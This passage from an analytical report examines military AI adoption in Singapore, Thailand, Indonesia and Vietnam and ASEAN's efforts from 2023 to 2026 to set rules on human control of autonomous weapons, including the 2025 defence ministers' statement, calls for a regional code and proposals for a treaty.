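Vietnam faces a far stronger rival in the South China Sea, which gives it an obvious reason to want cheap surveillance and faster decisions. It is the hardest of the four to assess because its armed forces disclose so little. No public source confirms that its military regularly uses an AI system, though it could well do so.

Bitzinger (2023), in *The Russia-Ukraine War*, reports that Vietnam accounted for 80 percent of Russian arms sales to Southeast Asia, and considers how the war would affect those sales. Vietnam's dependence on Russia could slow its adoption of AI, because Russia needs weapons and engineers for its own war, and because software from other countries may be hard to connect to Russian radars and ships whose designs the supplier keeps secret. But the dependence could also push Vietnam to develop its own systems or look for new partners, so the overall effect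 is uncertain.

In the Lowy Institute's *Time for an ASEAN agreement on lethal AI*, Ngô Di Lân of the Diplomatic Academy of Vietnam expects ASEAN's armed forces to remain behind stronger powers in autonomous systems for years. Ngô also worries about crowded waters where coastguards, navies, militia boats and civilian ships operate close together. If some of those vessels could act autonomously, political leaders might have only seconds to stop an incident. On this view, Vietnam could face the risks of military AI before adopting any itself, because a Vietnamese captain could meet another country's autonomous vessel.

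The table gives the most advanced use with public confirmation in each state, and marks whether it involves AI.

| State | Main drivers | Main constraints | Most advanced confirmed use | AI or remotely steered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Small population and territory | Few soldiers and engineers; no recent combat experience | Target detection and decision support, in exercises | AI, with humans deciding; the drone training for recruits needs no AI |
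| Thailand | Border fighting with Cambodia | Too few trained operators; unfinished doctrine; jamming | Surveillance drones in service | Remotely steered; no confirmed AI |
| Indonesia | Long coastlines and many islands to watch | Less agreement between government and military on technology | CH-4 drones in service | Remotely steered; no confirmed AI |
| Vietnam | Disputes in the South China Sea | Dependence on Russian arms | No confirmed use of AI | Unknown |

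## ASEAN's rules for military AI, 2023 to 2026

Southeast Asia in 2026 looks much like the East Asia that Wichuta described in 2022. ASEAN has detailed guidance for civilian AI, while its defence ministers have agreed only on broad principles for military AI. In 2025, officers and scholars from most member states asked the ministers for a code on military AI, but neither of the two documents the ministers adopted in October 2026 is such a code.

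### The civilian guide

ASEAN's digital ministers launched the voluntary ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024. Its principles include fairness, privacy, transparency, security and safety, but it does not address defence. Abdul Rahman describes it as guidance for public policy and the private sector. In 2025 ASEAN added an expanded guide, mainly about generative AI, and a roadmap for responsible AI up to 2030. According to Modern Diplomacy's *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* (2026), member states have taken up this guidance unevenly because some lack the money, institutions or skills.

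Some of the principles would suit a navy. Transparency, for instance, could require the makers of software that flags ships to tell crews how often it is wrong. But fairness and privacy are little help to a captain deciding whether to fire. In *When Regulating AI, ASEAN Should Remain Committed to Responsible Behaviour*, Priyandita argues that soldiers and police need specific guidelines on the human role in decisions, particularly decisions to use force. Wichuta had asked for much the same in East Asia.

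### The joint statement of February 2025

The defence ministers adopted their joint statement on AI in Penang on 26 February 2025. Malaysia had initiated it, according to VOV World, Vietnam's international broadcaster. In the text, which ASEAN (2025) published, the ministers note that their own defence establishments are already building AI into military applications. They expect benefits such as greater precision, and they list an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks. They then commit themselves to four things:

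- They will promote accountable and responsible use of AI, and ensure that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines".
- They will promote cooperation that narrows the gaps between member states, for example through training, joint research and technology transfer on agreed terms.
- They will build shared knowledge of AI, including through ASEAN's existing bodies for military cybersecurity.
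- They will encourage the expert working groups that ASEAN runs with eight partner countries to include AI in their work "where appropriate".

Only the first of these commitments restrains anyone, and it covers who is accountable for a machine's actions without limiting what the machine may do. A navy could arguably keep it while sending out an armed drone that picks a boat and fires on it, as long as the navy named the officer who launched the drone. The ministers mention human judgement and control over the use of force only in the preamble, where they recognise a need for safeguards but do not promise any.

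Some readers have overstated what the statement says. Siti Nurnabilah Haji Abd Rahman, a researcher at Brunei's defence ministry, credited it with transparency and "human-in-the-loop" oversight, which usually means that a person approves each action. The text never mentions transparency, and its phrase "judgement and control" could also describe an officer who chooses a drone's search area and then lets it hunt for targets without further approval.

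The ministers set no deadlines, asked for no national reports and assigned no body to check compliance. They also did not define military AI. An outsider could count the training courses that follow, or see whether a working group has put AI on its agenda, but would find it much harder to tell whether a member state was using AI responsibly. Wichuta had made a similar complaint about the Call to Action from the 2023 summit.

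The vagueness may have been partly deliberate. Abdul Rahman connects the ministers' emphasis on inclusivity to ASEAN's need to stay united while the major powers compete for influence. A more demanding text might have divided the members.

### The request for a code, and what came of it

In August 2025 the Track II Network of ASEAN Defence and Security Institutions (NADI) met in Pattaya, Thailand, to discuss AI. At Track II meetings, officers and scholars exchange views and give advice without binding their governments. Nine of the ten member countries at the time sent representatives. The list of participants does not include Cambodia, which was still in conflict with Thailand.

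NADI's *Chairman’s Report of Track II Network of ASEAN Defence and Security Institutions* (2025) records wide support for firmer rules. A brigadier general from the Indonesian armed forces' research centre proposed a permanent working group on defence AI and a code limiting its use. The speaker from Indonesia's defence university wanted the code to be binding. One of Malaysia's two speakers favoured binding regional policies in the long term, and the other preferred to add AI to ASEAN's existing cyber defence network. Vietnam's speaker asked for a code with guidelines, but wanted joint work on AI to begin in less sensitive fields.

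The participants observed that most of the region's AI initiatives focused on civilian uses and that the defence side was underdeveloped. Many participants worked for defence ministries or armed forces, which makes their observation the clearest sign that Wichuta's finding about East Asia also fits Southeast Asia. Their joint recommendations included a Code of Responsible Military AI, a long-term roadmap and a centre for sharing intelligence on AI threats. The recommendations did not include the Indonesian request for a binding code.

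The defence ministers next met on 31 October 2025 in Kuala Lumpur. They had already adopted the AI statement in February, although Malaysia's defence minister said before the Kuala Lumpur meetings that they would adopt it there, according to The Star's *ADMM adopts Asean observer team, disaster protocol and AI defence statement* (2025). In the Kuala Lumpur declaration, published by Singapore's defence ministry, ASEAN (2025) welcomed the statement and praised it for promoting stronger defence capabilities in AI, but did not mention human control. In the same declaration, the ministers adopted guidelines and a roadmap with milestones for the cyber defence network, so they can agree on a timetable, at least where their interests are closer.

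A day later the ministers met their eight partners, including China and the United States, in a larger forum called ADMM-Plus. The forum's statement does not mention AI, and it describes contributions to joint work as "flexible, voluntary, nonbinding" (ADMM-Plus, 2025). ASEAN's army chiefs discussed AI that November, but for disaster relief (MINDEF, 2025).

The Philippines, which chaired the meetings in 2026, had named AI as one of its key areas, according to Bernama's *Philippines to Push For Practical Defence Cooperation For ASEAN*. CNA's *Singapore warns technology becoming 'actor in its own right'* (2026) reported in July that Singapore would host a related event, the first ASEAN Regional Cyber Exercise. But the two documents the ministers adopted in Cebu on 28 October marked the anniversaries of a regional peace treaty and of the ADMM itself, though they could still mention AI in passing.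 *Gibo pushes rules-based defense cooperation at ADMM-Plus* (Angeles, 2026) does not list AI among the Philippine defence secretary's priorities at the wider forum the next day, which were international law, practical cooperation (mostly at sea), and food and energy security.

Singapore will chair the defence ministers' meetings in 2027 (AsiaOne, *Singapore takes over ASEAN defence meetings chairmanship from the Philippines*, 2026). It has more experience with military AI than Thailand, Indonesia or Vietnam, so it is well placed to revive the idea of a code. It is unclear whether Singapore wants one. At Pattaya, the speaker from Singapore recommended exchanges and exercises but did not ask for a code.

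### National rules

Singapore's defence ministry has had its own guiding principles since 2021, which say that military AI should be responsible, safe, reliable and robust. This put Singapore ahead of Japan as Wichuta described it in 2022. But the principles are short and include nothing like the procedure Japan later adopted, which lets reviewers cancel a weapon project before it starts. They also do not specify how much testing is enough, or how long an operator needs to check a target that the software has found.

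The Philippines has a narrower rule. Priyandita notes that its defence forces banned apps that use AI to generate personal portraits. The ban addresses the risk that an adversary could exploit such apps, and does not concern weapons. It is easier to enforce than a principle such as "robust" because a sergeant can tell whether a soldier has broken it.

Other armed forces may have secret instructions. These could restrain their own troops but would do little to reassure neighbouring countries.

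### Summits and the UN talks

Singapore endorsed the Call to Action at the first REAIM summit, but endorsing such a loose document is fairly weak evidence of how a state will behave. Votes at the UN General Assembly are also fairly weak evidence, because its resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding. The Assembly passed the first of these resolutions in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. No Southeast Asian state voted against it or abstained.

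Governments reveal more when they negotiate over wording, as a group of government experts does under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which China submitted its position paper. Liu points out that among ASEAN members, only Cambodia, Laos, the Philippines and Singapore have joined the treaty, which lets them take full part in the group's decisions. Vietnam has signed but not ratified it, and Thailand attends as an observer.

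Liu describes the positions of three countries, which differed at the group's session in September 2025. Thailand joined a call to begin negotiating a treaty or other instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The Philippines supports a legally binding instrument but did not join a statement calling for negotiations, which Brazil read out. Liu suggests that its delegation may have disliked the wording or lacked time to consult Manila. Singapore, Australia, Britain, Canada and others backed a more cautious statement that discussed next steps but did not call for negotiations.

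Liu wants more Southeast Asian states to take part, because the definition under debate could cover weapons the region already has. Vietnamese frigates, for example, carry the Palma, a gun and missile system that defends a ship at close range. The definition might also cover loitering munitions, which are drones that circle until they find a target and then crash into it. Indonesia and Malaysia have shown interest in these. None of these weapons necessarily uses AI. If Vietnam stays outside the treaty, it will have no vote on whether the rules cover its ships.

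This is a good argument for attending, but a small delegation may not change much. The major arms producers are also in the group, and a state that fears restrictions on its frigates might join to weaken the rules. Joining is also slow because a state usually has to pass legislation first.

Thailand's diplomacy may also be ahead of opinion at home. NIDA Poll's *Drons for Military and National Security Missions* (2025) reports a telephone survey from that November, between the October peace accord with Cambodia and the renewed clashes in December. Among respondents who knew of drones, about 74 percent supported using lethal autonomous weapons in Thai military and security missions. The pollsters had described these as weapons under no human control or command. Nearly half of the same respondents said they were very unfamiliar with such weapons, so the support may not be firm. Asked who should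 be responsible if such a weapon attacked civilians or friendly troops, with several answers allowed, 44 percent named the military leadership, 39 percent the unit commander, and only 13 percent the designers, programmers or data providers.

### Practical cooperation or a treaty

Muhammad Faizal Abdul Rahman (2025) thinks ASEAN should start with what its defence ministries already do together. He argues in *AI in Defence* that armed forces will adopt AI whatever ASEAN decides, so the ministries should monitor the risks jointly and share their analysis. He also wants defence officials to talk to ASEAN's civilian working group on AI, which belongs to a separate branch of the organisation.

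In one of his examples, a joint naval exercise would use AI to analyse how vessels behave and predict what their crews intend. The navies could then use what they learned to design confidence-building measures, such as giving notice before they fly drones near a maritime border or agreeing on a minimum level of human oversight. This requires no new treaty. But an exercise about smugglers may teach the participants little about weapons, and they could go on holding exercises for years without agreeing on a minimum level of human oversight.

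Ngô prefers a narrow agreement with a time limit. It would prohibit systems that select and strike human targets without further oversight, require a human veto over any lethal action, and suspend the riskiest deployments for at least three to five years. Governments would also notify each other of tests and set up a hotline for incidents. Ngô cites the risk of escalation at machine speed and points out that Southeast Asian forces will import much of this technology, along with suppliers' assumptions about when to shoot, which may not suit crowded sea lanes.

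The veto could mean that a human must approve the shot, or only that a human can abort after the system has chosen its own target. Ngô describes systems of both kinds. Under the weaker meaning, the drone that gives its operator five seconds to cancel would be legal.

The need for consensus is the most obvious obstacle. An article on Fulcrum that also calls for a binding treaty or code concedes that it would be far harder to agree on than voluntary guidance. Ngô proposes that the agreement enter into force once a set number of states have ratified it, so that a willing group could go first. The treaty Ngô takes as a model, which made Southeast Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone, needed only seven ratifications, but all ten Southeast Asian states of the time had signed it in 1995. A ratification threshold prevents a reluctant government from delaying a finished text, but does little if that government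 blocks the drafting. The willing states could negotiate outside ASEAN, though they would then lose some of the authority that makes a regional agreement attractive.

Member states also see different threats. One analyst quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Asean urged to address AI threats amid South China Sea tensions* (2025) contrasted Malaysia's good relations with China with the position of the Philippines, a US ally with claims in the South China Sea. The Philippines might want autonomous boats to offset China's larger fleet, while landlocked Laos has no such need. Similar tensions appeared at the October 2026 meetings, where the United States proposed a new framework for defence cooperation with ASEAN. Cepeda (2026), in *Singapore to steer ‘mutually beneficial’ US-ASEAN defence framework amid regional sensitivities*, reported that Southeast Asian states were weighing closer ties with Washington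 against Chinese sensitivities. Muhammad Faizal's non-combat projects avoid most of these tensions because few governments object to better disaster relief, but they leave out the weapons on which the members disagree.

Verifying compliance may be the hardest problem. Under the nuclear treaty, international inspectors can measure and account for nuclear material. But an inspector who opened an armed drone might find the same camera and recognition software whether or not a person has to approve the shot, and a technician could remove the approval step the next day. Modern Diplomacy's *From Malacca to the Sulu Sea, AI is rewriting maritime security* proposes that an annex to the February 2025 statement define human control and require systems to log events. Logs would help investigators after an incident if the navy handed them over unaltered, but it might well refuse because they could reveal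 what its sensors can detect.

Rules about visible behaviour are easier to check. If states had to announce drone flights near a maritime border, a neighbour with good radar could often spot an unannounced flight, but it wouldn't know whether the drone was using AI.
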